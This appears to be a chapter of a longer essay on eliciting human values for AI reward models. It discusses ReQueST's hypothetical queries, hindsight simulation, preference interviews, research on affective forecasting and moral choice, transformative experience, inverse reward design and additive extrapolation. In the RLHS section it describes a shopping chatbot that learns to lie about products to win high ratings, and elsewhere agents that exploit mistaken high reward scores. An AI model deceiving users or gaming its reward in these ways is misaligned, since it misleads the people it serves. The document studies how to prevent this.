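Developers could look for unforeseen consequences of a spec or a reward model by simulating situations and asking people to judge them. A *hypothetical query* is a request for a person to judge a described or simulated situation that has not occurred. These queries avoid one limit in the reward-identification theorems. Watching the woman on the river bank can't show how she values an island that no boat can reach, but anyone can describe the island and ask her.

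The hard part is deciding which simulated situations to ask people about. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a program that chooses them automatically, using a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

### One dilemma that separates two value systems

Reddy and colleagues explain the idea with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a driver can let a train continue or divert it onto another track. Suppose a machine is trying to learn whether the driver is a consequentialist or a deontologist. A consequentialist wants to minimize the number of people harmed, while a deontologist, in this example, thinks it wrong to divert the train onto anyone, even to save more people.

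| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Diverts | Diverts |
| 0 | 2 | Continues | Continues |
| 1 | 4 | Continues | Continues |
| 5 | 1 | Diverts | Continues |

If the first three situations are common and the last almost never happens, a million ordinary journeys won't reveal which kind of driver this is, but one answer about the last situation will. The implant case likewise distinguishes the contentment function from the report function, but somebody has to think of it first. ReQueST searches for such cases automatically.

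### How the program chooses its questions

ReQueST starts with recordings of an environment, which in the original method can come from random exploration with no person involved. It uses these recordings to train a simulator that predicts what each action leads to and estimates how likely any sequence of events is. It then uses the simulator to compose short trajectories that never happened and shows them to a user, who labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. It retrains its reward model on these labels and repeats the process with new trajectories until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. An agent acts in the real environment only after that.

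The ideal question is the one whose answer would most improve the agent's later performance. Nobody can calculate that without knowing where the agent will end up, so the program uses four substitutes and composes a separate trajectory for each:

- *High uncertainty*: several reward models trained on the same labels disagree about it as much as possible.
- *High predicted reward*: the reward model scores it as highly as possible. If the user doesn't like it, the program has found a mistake that an agent would have exploited.
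- *Low predicted reward*: the reward model scores it as badly as possible. This produces labels for disasters, which ordinary data seldom contain.
- *Novelty*: it differs as much as possible from everything the user has already labelled.

If all the reward models had learned the report function, a search for uncertainty would miss the implant, but a search for high reward would find it. A wrong score is dangerous in a capable AI system because the system can search for high-scoring options and act on them. ReQueST uses the same kind of search to find situations for a person to judge before any action is taken, which is probably the most valuable idea in the method.

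The search for low reward matters too, as Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) show for robots in *Position*. They tested three reward models whose training had included few or no real failures. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts as human judges did when the robots picked up and placed objects, but only 52% to 62%, little better than guessing, when the robots used tools. In one video, a robot told to avoid a bowl knocked a lid into it, and all three models still gave the attempt high rewards. Adding videos of real failures to one model's instructions improved its agreement with people.

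A search without any restraint would often produce nonsense, so ReQueST also rewards realism. If $J(\tau)$ measures how well a trajectory $\tau$ meets one of the four aims, and $p(\tau)$ is its probability according to the simulator, the program looks for the trajectory with the highest value of

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Suppose an empty track has a probability of 1 in 10 and the trolley dilemma 1 in 1,000, and the reward models' disagreement is 0.1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the totals are −0.02 and 0.25, so the program shows the user the dilemma. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they are −0.36 and −0.78, so it shows the empty track and learns very little from the answer. With $\lambda = 0$, realism doesn't count, and the user may get a scene that makes no sense.

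### Results with simulated users

In the 2019 experiments, the "users" were programs, not people, and they gave the correct labels, so the results show how well ReQueST chooses questions when every answer is right.

Reddy and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, a program had to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 4, although its training environment contained only 5 to 9. In the second, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. The third was a car-racing game with the same conditions in training and testing. With the baseline methods, people could judge only events that really happened in the training environment.

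ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as the baselines'. On the map, its reward model classified every unsafe position as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models classified none of them as unsafe, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The map also shows how the search for high reward corrected a mistake much like the CoinRun agent's. The first demonstrations went up and to the right to reach the goal, and the reward model predicted high reward for going further in that direction, past the goal. The program therefore presented the top right corner to the simulated user, who labelled it neutral. After a few more queries, the trajectories with the highest predicted reward clustered at the goal.

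These advantages depended on the agent facing something new. When the researchers tested the digit and map systems in their training environments, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse. The best value of $\lambda$ also varied by task. Fully realistic questions worked best for the car, unrealistic ones were essential on the map, and an intermediate value was best for digits. A developer who doesn't know what situations an agent will face can't easily tell which value to use.

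Moreover, in two of the tasks, the simulator already covered the unfamiliar part. The researchers trained the digit generator on images of all ten digits, so the program could generate a 3 and request a label for it. They wrote the map simulator by hand, so a question could place the agent anywhere, including inside the trap. The tests weren't trivial, because the program still had to learn the names of the digits and the location of the trap. But nobody has a collection of unlabelled recordings of people with implants on which to train a simulator.

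### Real people in a simulated arena

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples without falling off the edge of a 3D arena, a computer game that stood in for the real world. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, and the researchers trained a simulator on the recordings. Scoring clips from the simulator took another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum if it came too close to the edge.

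The finished agent collected two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three, but only after falling off more than 900 times. Training with ReQueST involved between a twentieth and a third as many falls, all of them accidents by contractors while they were exploring.

The researchers then removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, trained a new simulator and collected new scores. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one. People can therefore teach a machine to avoid something its simulator has no record of, if the simulator shows what leads up to it. Some dangers give no visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where everything looks fine until the grip opens. The implant may be a similar case if the first day with one looks like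 any other good day.

The contractors had instructions on what to reward, including how high to draw the curve at various distances from an apple. The experiment shows that people can convey a known goal through a simulator. It doesn't test whether they can work out what they think of a situation without instructions.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST takes a lot of computing and keeps the user waiting between rounds of questions. In their method, a user drives a car around the learned simulator for a few minutes and is free to crash. The user then compares clips from those drives and gives reasons for each preference, such as one car going onto the grass. In tests with real users, this method greatly reduced the computing needed and sometimes improved the driving.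 But the user decides which futures to explore, so a danger the user doesn't think of will turn up only by accident.

### Ratings after a simulated outcome

Simulation can also help when people rate advice before they see its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise shoppers. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the chatbot falsely tells her that one of the televisions on sale has it. She is pleased and gives a high rating, so training on her rating rewards the lie. In RLHS, or "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", a language model simulates the result of the purchase before the advice is rated. The simulated result doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the television, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

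Another language model supplied the ratings for training, but 200 people took part in the test:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings showed almost no sign that one chatbot was much worse than the other. But the outcome was unusually easy to convey, since buyers learned only whether the product met a requirement the researchers had given them. Liang and colleagues accept that simple questions may not be enough when consequences happen over many stages.

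Hindsight could even make matters worse in the implant case. If the raters are simulated residents who already have the implant, all 100 will say they are content, and the machine will learn the report function from their hindsight. To avoid this, the judges would have to be people who had watched the outcome but did not have an implant themselves.

### Questions in words

Sometimes a written description can replace a simulator. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. One of the three topics was when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked one participant about taking bread from a large company that wouldn't notice, to feed a family. The participant had no problem with that but added that stealing to get back at the company would be different,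 a distinction that a label of "good" or "unsafe" would not have recorded.

The study had 388 participants across all topics and methods. On the bread cases, GPT-4 predicted people's answers better after an interview than without one, but the study was too small to show that interviews work better than asking people to write a paragraph about their views. Such paragraphs can mislead. In another part of the study, one participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. It makes sense to ask about cases because people may not know their own rule until they see a case that breaks it.

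The researchers also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. This worked well for email addresses and reading recommendations but not for the moral questions, so ReQueST's results with simulated users may not carry over to moral questions put to people. Asking people questions may also change their answers. The interviews had no visible effect on people's later judgments, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot can change them.

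A more recent method looks for gaps in what people have already taught. In the main example in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot's software detects the neglected feature from the demonstrations, discards what it had inferred about that feature, and asks the user to compare two movements that differ mainly in it. In simulations, the learned reward after five questions was 13% better than with a standard way of choosing questions, and 30.8% better in the most favourable case.

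Twelve people then tried the method, sometimes with a note telling them which feature the robot was uncertain about. The targeted questions and the notes each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. But in simulations with a single neglected feature, the version with notes improved quickly and then got worse. If people attend only to the distance from the person, we can't learn from their answers how to weigh that distance against the distance from the laptop. One participant shared this worry and wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature.

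Merker and colleagues also assume a list of candidate features. Their list for the coffee task had eight entries, including the distances to an apple and a fork. If the town's list included reports of contentment but not contentment itself, no choice of questions would reveal the difference between them.

### What simulators and summaries leave out

Even if people could accurately judge lives they have never lived, they could judge only what they are shown. In Rahtz and colleagues' simulator, apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to give a score of zero when a clip was too blurry to follow, so the reward model learned a neutral score for whatever the simulator couldn't render.

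Sharper pictures would fix that but could hide a worse problem. A simulator trained on ordinary towns might show people with implants going to work, laughing at jokes and phoning their mothers, because people who call themselves content usually do those things. A resident who watched this would probably approve. Her answer would then be used to train the reward model as if she had judged the implant, when she had actually judged a town full of contented people.

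Even a perfect simulator would produce far more than anyone could watch. A year in a town of 100 people contains 876,000 hours of experience, and a judge might have ten minutes to review it. Suppose she gets a summary: "All 100 residents report being content, and nobody has asked for their implant to be removed." This could be true, and many people would label it good. That label would be worse than no label, because it would be evidence for the report function. People would probably change the label if the summary added that only 10 residents are actually content, but whoever wrote the summary would already have to know that this fact mattered.

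Judges could instead ask follow-up questions or explore the simulation themselves, as Kazantzidis and colleagues' drivers did. That helps if something makes them suspicious. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a user may not be able to judge long and complicated behaviour, such as running a public transport system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments. They suggest giving the user AI assistance, but then the verdict also depends on which details the assistant selects.

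Three labels are also too few for some cases. If the program asked about the copied woman, one user might answer "unsafe" and another "neutral", and averaging their answers would hide their disagreement. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a user can stop when the questions with the most uncertain reward predictions are also ambiguous to the user. In the copied woman's case, this would be useful because it would identify a question people still have to settle.

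### More futures than questions

Suppose 30 changes could each either happen or not. That makes more than a billion possible futures. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors took 90 seconds to score a short clip. At that rate, one person would need about 3,000 years without a break to judge every future.

Nobody would need to ask about every combination of features if values combined in a simple way. If each of the 30 features added or subtracted a fixed amount, 31 well-chosen questions with exact numerical answers would determine every score. If pairs of features could also matter, as when an implant is acceptable only with consent, the 435 possible pairs would require 435 more questions. Needing fewer questions depends on an assumption about how values combine, which is an inductive bias. If three features matter only in combination, the answers to all 466 questions could still perfectly fit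 the assumption that only single features and pairs matter.

ReQueST's four searches use a limited budget sensibly, but they depend on what the reward models have already learned. Suppose a future would be wonderful, but all the models score it as mediocre. Three of the four searches will miss it, because its scores are neither high nor low and differ little between models. Only the search for novelty might find it, but in the digit task that search soon began producing near-copies of the same few digits. This kind of mistake mostly leads to missed opportunities, since an agent wouldn't choose that future either.

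A future that is terrible but scores highly is more dangerous. To find it before the agent acts on it, the search for questions must be at least as thorough as the agent's own search for plans. The two searches were fairly evenly matched in the 2019 experiments because the agent planned with the same kind of simulator that produced the questions. But if a system could invent an implant that its developers' simulator can't represent, it would have options that no earlier search could have asked people about.

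## Dialysis patients and healthy forecasters: errors in judging lives one has not lived

Asking people about simulated futures, as ReQueST does, helps only if they can judge what they are shown. Nobody can compare a resident's verdict on the implant with life in a town full of implants, but psychologists can make this kind of comparison for illness. They ask healthy people how they would feel if they had a disease, then ask people who have it how they feel. Psychologists call predicting one's feelings in circumstances one has not experienced *affective forecasting*.

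Kidney failure is a useful test because the treatment sounds grim. In haemodialysis, a machine filters the patient's blood, usually three times a week for about three hours at a time. Patients must follow a strict diet and drink very little. A 1978 study found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Either the healthy people were wrong or the patients were overstating their quality of life, perhaps to avoid seeming to complain to their carers.

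### A week of moods

To find out which, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, recorded people's moods as they happened. They recruited 49 dialysis patients in Michigan and matched each with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a pocket computer that beeped at random moments through the day. They then rated how they had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times.

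At the end of the week, both groups read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated how much time they would spend in each mood if that life were theirs. The researchers asked most of the healthy people to imagine they had been on dialysis for at least a year.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated for a typical week of their own | 0.61 | 0.67 |
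| Estimated for the dialysis patient's life | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimated for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | |

Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.05 points, from 0.67 to −0.38. The recorded moods of patients and healthy people differed by 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. The true difference could be as large as about 0.3, still less than a third of what healthy people expected. They expected to feel bad on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients mostly felt good.

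Patients who read the description gave almost the same estimate for it as for their own typical week, so it wasn't too gloomy. But the patients were also mistaken in thinking they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, which is well above what healthy people recorded.

### Adaptation and attention

Riis and colleagues think the main cause is that people don't foresee how much they will adapt. A healthy person who imagines dialysis may be imagining the first week, but every patient had been on it for at least three months, and many had been ill for much longer.

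Another possible cause is the *focusing illusion*, in which people think about what would change and forget what would stay the same. Someone imagining dialysis pictures the needle and the diet, but a patient also spends time watching television and talking with her sister. In an earlier experiment, football fans made less extreme predictions about how a result would affect them if they first listed what else they would be doing that week. The evidence is weaker for illness, and Riis and colleagues cite two studies that count against this explanation.

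Healthy people also underrated their own moods, remembering the week as averaging 0.60 when they had recorded an average of 0.83. Someone who thinks her present life is less pleasant than it is will probably underrate other lives too, but this accounts for only a small part of the error.

### Can the patients' answers be trusted?

Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and the most miserable may have refused. Many of those who refused did answer a short questionnaire, and they rated their typical mood at 0.74, much like the participants. They gave only a single rating instead of a week of records, but it gives no sign that the participants were unusually cheerful.

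A harder problem is that patients may use the scale differently. If illness has lowered their standards, they may call a feeling "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues can't rule this out but doubt it, because in their other work the disagreement between patients and healthy people was larger on scales with clearly defined points.

The patients' estimate of 1.16 for a healthy life could support either view. Riis and colleagues take it as a sign that patients don't realise how well they have adapted. But if patients use the scale more generously, they would also rate a healthy life higher than healthy people do. In that case, the real loss from dialysis might be the 0.46 points between 1.16 and 0.70, and healthy people's estimate of the loss would still be more than double that.

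A weekly average can also hide bad days. *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease*, a more recent study that also questioned patients several times a day for a week, found worse symptoms on treatment days. Healthy people may therefore be less wrong about how patients feel on those days than about how they feel overall.

People also care about more than mood. A cheerful patient can still badly want a new kidney so that she can travel or go back to work. If a value model learned from the mood records that kidney failure hardly matters, it would be making much the same mistake as the report function, because it would be treating one sign of a good life as a complete measure of it.

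### What people think they are being asked

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the way psychologists asked their questions had exaggerated people's errors in predicting their feelings. In a typical study, a researcher tells people to imagine an event and asks how happy they will feel "in general" some days after it. Once the event has happened, the researcher asks how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people who have just been told to imagine an event take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think of it, so their predictions would be about a different feeling from the one they later report.

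They tested this on 394 American students before and after the 2008 presidential election. Students predicted equally strong feelings whether they were asked about their happiness in general or their happiness about Barack Obama's victory. After the election, those who reported their general happiness had overestimated the effect, especially John McCain's supporters. Those who reported their feelings about the result had been quite accurate, with a correlation of 0.89 between predicted and reported feelings, compared with 0.30 for general happiness. Some of that 0.89 is easy to achieve, since the students included both candidates' supporters and everyone knew which result they wanted.

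In a second experiment, at least three quarters of the people who got the general question said they thought it was about the election. Clarifying the question helped. Students predicted less extreme reactions to an exam grade when researchers first asked how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood.

Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated their future feelings most when they reported their general feelings after a delay, by 0.80 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large effect. When people reported their feelings about the event itself immediately afterwards, the average error was almost exactly zero.

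The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who did much of the original research, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out studies that contradicted its claim, miscoded others, and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. With their corrections, the estimated error for immediate feelings about an event rose from zero to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

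Part of the dispute was over what counts as a delay. In one of Gilbert's experiments, people read about a child's death and then answered a few questions about the quality of the writing before saying how they felt. Wilson and Gilbert thought these people were obviously still reacting to the story. Levine and colleagues tested this with a similar experiment in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). One group predicted how bad they would feel after reading such an article, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who reported their feelings straight after reading it averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. After the questions about the writing, the average was 3.41, and after a neutral two-minute video it was 2.93.

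So a strong feeling can fade within minutes, and a person who predicts it correctly may still be wrong about the rest of her day. The two sides disagree about how well people foresee their feelings about an event, but both accept that people overestimate its effect on their lives as a whole. A value model must estimate this overall effect for the implant.

The misunderstanding that Levine and colleagues found probably doesn't explain the dialysis result. Riis and colleagues asked people to divide a typical week among five moods, which is hard to mistake for a question about moments spent thinking about dialysis. The patients also answered the same question about the same description without making the error.

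### Five mice and a button

Researchers can check people's predictions of their moods against recorded moods. But they can check what people say they would *choose* only against what they do, which isn't obviously a better guide to their values than what they say.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, made this comparison with a version of the trolley problem. Each student entered a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse got a shock, but the students didn't learn this until afterwards.

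Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% left the shock directed at the five mice. In a separate group of 83 who only read about the situation, 34% said they would do so. The students had answered ten ordinary trolley-style dilemmas beforehand. These answers helped predict what people said they would do about the imaginary mice. They did not predict what people did about the real ones, though they did predict how much the students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

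The finding about prediction is weaker than it looks. Two other psychologists pointed out that how well the answers predicted choices didn't differ significantly between the real and imaginary cases. Bostyn and Roets (2019) agreed and said that the study was far too small to test for such a difference. The students also said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come, though most still felt very uncomfortable. Some may have pressed the button partly because they suspected that it did nothing.

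A larger experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, removed that doubt by giving people real shocks. Each of 794 participants could let two volunteers receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. This time, answers to imaginary dilemmas did predict behaviour moderately well, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Answers to hypothetical questions therefore seem to predict only a little of what people will do.

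The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. One participant said that the pair at least had each other, while the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. A question worded only as "two people or one" includes none of this, so a reward model trained on the answers could learn to score options only by the number of victims.

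Either the real choice or the hypothetical one may misrepresent what a person values. A student with 20 seconds and a ticking timer may do something she would reject on reflection, and a student at a desk may fail to imagine the mice. FeldmanHall and colleagues found in 2012 that people were more willing to hurt someone for money in reality than in a hypothetical version, but few of us would say that their greed showed what they really valued. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, because somebody has to decide which of the two answers is the mistake.

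### Becoming a vampire

The healthy people in the dialysis study gave a wrong estimate, which better information could have corrected. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot estimate the value of some experiences before having them.

*Transformative Experience* (2014) presents a thought experiment in which you have one chance to become a humane vampire, who drinks only the blood of well-treated farm animals. You would be immortal, fast and strong, but also undead. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you that it is the best thing ever. The book asks whether you should join them.

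Paul's argument starts with how we usually make big personal decisions. We imagine what each life would be like and pick the one we would prefer. This can fail for two reasons. An experience may be *epistemically transformative*, meaning it teaches you something you can't learn without having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, a fruit with a strange flavour. An experience may also be *personally transformative*, meaning it changes your core preferences or life goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* says that falling in love for the first time tends to do both.

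If an experience does both, you can't work out how much you would enjoy the new life. Even if you could, you wouldn't know whether to judge it by your present preferences or the ones you would have afterwards. The vampires' enthusiasm doesn't help you decide which preferences to use, because they judge by vampire preferences. Paul concludes that you can't make the choice rationally in the usual way.

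One reply is that we can know something about an experience's value without being able to imagine it. A healthy person who can't picture life on dialysis can look up the patients' moods. Paul answers that other people's experiences may not tell you what yours would be like. That is fair, but it proves less than she wants, because we accept the same uncertainty when we take a medicine that works for most people.

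*Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* makes a different objection, that Paul's strict definition of transformative experiences gives her a strong conclusion but passes over how people can learn to better imagine themselves in new circumstances. Someone deciding about dialysis could spend a day on a ward and talk to patients about their weekends. She still wouldn't know exactly what living on dialysis was like, but she would probably stop expecting to be miserable.

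People can also judge some changes without knowing what they would feel like. Suppose an implant would make a mother stop caring about her children. She can refuse the implant without knowing how indifference feels, because she objects to what would happen to the children. In the case of the copied woman, people can likewise argue over whether the copy consented without knowing what it is like to be a copy.

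These replies largely deal with the epistemic half of the argument. They don't settle whose preferences should count, because the mother would be happy about the implant once she had it. Most of us would side with her as she is now, but we don't always side with the earlier person. A teenager may dread becoming the kind of adult who enjoys gardening, and we don't usually think he should be protected from that change.

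### Asking someone who has been there

One remedy for unreliable imagination is to ask somebody who has had the experience. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). Women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a man. Some first saw his photograph and read his profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted more accurately. Another experiment, in which people predicted how they would feel after another person evaluated them, had the same result. Yet people believed that the profile, or a preview of the evaluation, would be the better guide.

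The dialysis figures support the same conclusion. They imply that the moods of two randomly chosen patients typically differed by about 0.7 points, while a healthy person's forecast typically missed a random patient's mood by about 1.4. A healthy person would therefore have roughly halved the typical error by asking one patient how she felt and expecting to feel the same.

If nobody has experienced something, there is no one to ask about it. For a reversible change that affects one person at a time, such as a new diet, a small trial would be a sensible way to learn. But a small trial isn't possible for a change that happens to everyone at once, and if the change is irreversible, volunteers find out what it is like only after they can no longer go back.

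A trial also needs volunteers whose reports mean the same thing afterward as they did before. A woman who has been on a date with a man has much the same tastes as before. A dialysis patient may have lower standards than she used to, and researchers can try to check for this with better scales. Implant wearers' reports would be worthless, so researchers would need evidence outside the implant's control, such as whether wearers still seek out things they used to enjoy. They would have to decide in advance what to look for.

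### Which hypothetical questions are safest

People's judgments are most reliable when the answer doesn't depend on a life they haven't lived. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors, for example, could see how close an agent came to the edge and had instructions on how to score it. Predictions about an immediate reaction to a familiar kind of event are also fairly reliable, since the error is medium-sized even by Wilson and Gilbert's figures.

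Asking people which of two outcomes is better is usually safer than asking how much better it is. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, a review of this research, reports that people are very accurate about whether an event will feel good or bad. The dialysis forecasts are an exception, but even there healthy people were right that kidney failure would not make them happier, and were mostly wrong about the size of its effect.

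The size of a loss matters as soon as a machine has to make trade-offs. Suppose a town can prevent either ten cases of kidney failure or three of severe depression, and that people correctly expect depression to lower their mood by 1.5 points. If we count only mood and use the healthy people's forecast for dialysis, preventing the kidney failure saves 10.5 points and preventing the depression saves 4.5. With the recorded difference of 0.13, preventing the kidney failure saves only 1.3 points, so the town should prevent the depression. Preference comparisons have the same problem, because a reward model infers how much better one option is from how consistently people choose it, and people who share a mistaken forecast will choose very consistently.

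Questions about long-term well-being in an unfamiliar life are therefore much riskier. Developers can reduce the error by asking about ordinary weeks instead of "how you would feel", mentioning what would stay the same, and sharing any reports from people in similar circumstances. For moral questions, it helps to ask what *should* happen rather than what the person would do, and to include the history and relationships that Bostyn's participants cared about.

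Feedback is most open to doubt when an option would change the person giving it. A resident considering an implant that would give her new wishes may be right that she does not want it now. If she would nevertheless be glad of it afterwards, both answers are sincere, and more accurate forecasting would not make them agree.

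## The lava example: judging a new option by its familiar features

Healthy people imagine life on dialysis using things they already know, such as needles and diets. A value model can treat an unfamiliar option in much the same way. It breaks the option down into features, looks up what each one was worth in the training data, and adds up the results. This gives the right answer only if the features are familiar and the option's value equals the sum of their values.

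### A weight that no comparison can reveal

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer called Alice who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that covers those and the target. When deployed, the robot comes to a patch of lava, which Alice never considered.

The robot calculates the reward for a route by counting the squares of each kind, multiplying each count by a weight, and adding the results. In one of the experiments, the weights were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The weight for lava, $w$, is unknown.

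| Map | Route to the target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Five squares of dirt | 1 + 0.5 + 0 × $w$ = 1.5 |
| Training | Three squares of grass | 1 − 0.6 + 0 × $w$ = 0.4 |
| Deployment | Four squares of grass | 1 − 0.8 + 0 × $w$ = 0.2 |
| Deployment | Two squares of lava | 1 + 2 × $w$ |

On the training map, the dirt route scores 1.1 points higher than the grass route. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone with these values would prefer the dirt route 75% of the time, whether $w$ is −1,000, 0 or 1,000. No training route crosses lava, so every comparison multiplies $w$ by zero. On the new map, the robot should drive through the lava if $w$ is above −0.4, but the training data contain no evidence about whether it is.

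A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which gives each possible value of $w$ a probability before the learner has seen any data. It then raises the probability of the values that predict the data best. Here all the values predict the data equally well, so the prior doesn't change. A prior can also link the weights, for instance by assuming that all kinds of ground are about equally good. Data about grass and dirt will then change the estimate for lava, but only because of the assumed link.

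Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. She chose the function because it led to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. Any other function that leads to the same behaviour on those maps could also be what she meant, including one with a huge penalty for lava. *Inverse reward design* is the task of working out which functions she could have meant.

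Even if the robot knows the range of $w$, it can still choose the lava. If it considers every $w$ from −10 to 10 equally likely, the lava route has an average score of 1, which beats 0.2 for the grass. The researchers therefore made the robot plan for the worst weight in a sample. With $w$ at −10, the lava route scores −19, so the robot takes the grass. They acknowledge that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. They suggest asking the designer about such cases, as ReQueST later did with simulated situations.

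A cautious robot also needs a baseline to compare its options with. If the baseline is itself one of the options, it always scores zero, and the robot will choose it unless another option is better under every weight the robot considers. The choice of baseline therefore largely determines what the robot does when it is unsure.

In a harder test, the robot had only 50 measurements of each square and no lava detector. When Alice's reward was a weighted sum of these raw measurements, the cautious robot still avoided the lava. The robot did worse when she first trained a program to sort every square into dirt, grass or target, because that program had no category for lava and sometimes classified it as the target.

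### New combinations of familiar features

An option can also be new because it combines familiar things in a way nobody has tried. Suppose the town scores 6 as it is, 8 with only clean water added, and 7 with only a new park. If the effects of the two improvements add up, a town with both scores 8 + 7 − 6 = 9, and we can work this out without having seen such a town.

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, worked out when this kind of reasoning is safe. They studied *additive* functions, which have the form

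$$f(x_1, x_2) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2).$$

Each part can be any function, so the value of a park could rise with its size and then fall, but the form doesn't allow the park's value to depend on the water. One example is predicting lightning storms from rainfall and temperature. On the west coast of the United States, rain comes mostly in the cold of winter, while on the east coast it doesn't. A model trained in the west will therefore encounter new combinations of familiar temperatures and amounts of rain in the east.

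They proved that two additive functions that agree on the training data also agree on new combinations if two conditions hold. First, every value of each feature must have occurred somewhere in training, which excludes lava. Second, the combinations in the training data must be connected. Suppose the data contain only towns with neither improvement, which score 6, and towns with both, which score 9. Water and parks have both occurred, but the combinations aren't connected, so water could account for all three extra points or none. The score of one town with water and no park would determine how many points come from water.

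With enough connections, a small amount of data can determine many other values. For example, in a table with ten rows for the values of one feature and ten columns for the values of another, 19 well-placed entries are enough to work out the other 81.

Features that nearly always go together are almost as bad as disconnected ones. Dong and Ma's theorem limits how much the average squared error can grow when two features that follow bell curves start to vary separately. If their correlation in training was 0.5, the error can become at most 4 times as large. At 0.99 the limit is 200 times, and at 1 there is no limit.

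Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, used the same arithmetic to recognise birds. Their running example has pictures of land birds on land, land birds on water and water birds on water, but none of water birds on land. Adding the first and third combinations and subtracting the second gives the missing one. They assume a looser kind of additivity, about how probable an image is, and prove that even under this assumption no model is guaranteed to extrapolate to combinations this arithmetic can't reach.

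All of this assumes that the true function is additive, or close to it. The scores below are for a useful operation.

| | No operation | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient agreed | 0 | 8 |
| Patient did not agree | 0 | ? |

The three known cells satisfy both of Dong and Ma's conditions. An additive function must therefore give the missing cell a value of 8 + 0 − 0 = 8, which makes a forced operation as good as one the patient wanted. Most people would rate it far below zero, perhaps at −10. Consent matters a great deal if a surgeon operates and hardly at all if nobody does. This kind of dependence is called an *interaction*.

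We could fix the sum by adding a third feature, "operation without consent", with a weight of −18. But none of the three known cases has that feature, so its weight doesn't affect any comparison between them, just as the weight for lava didn't.

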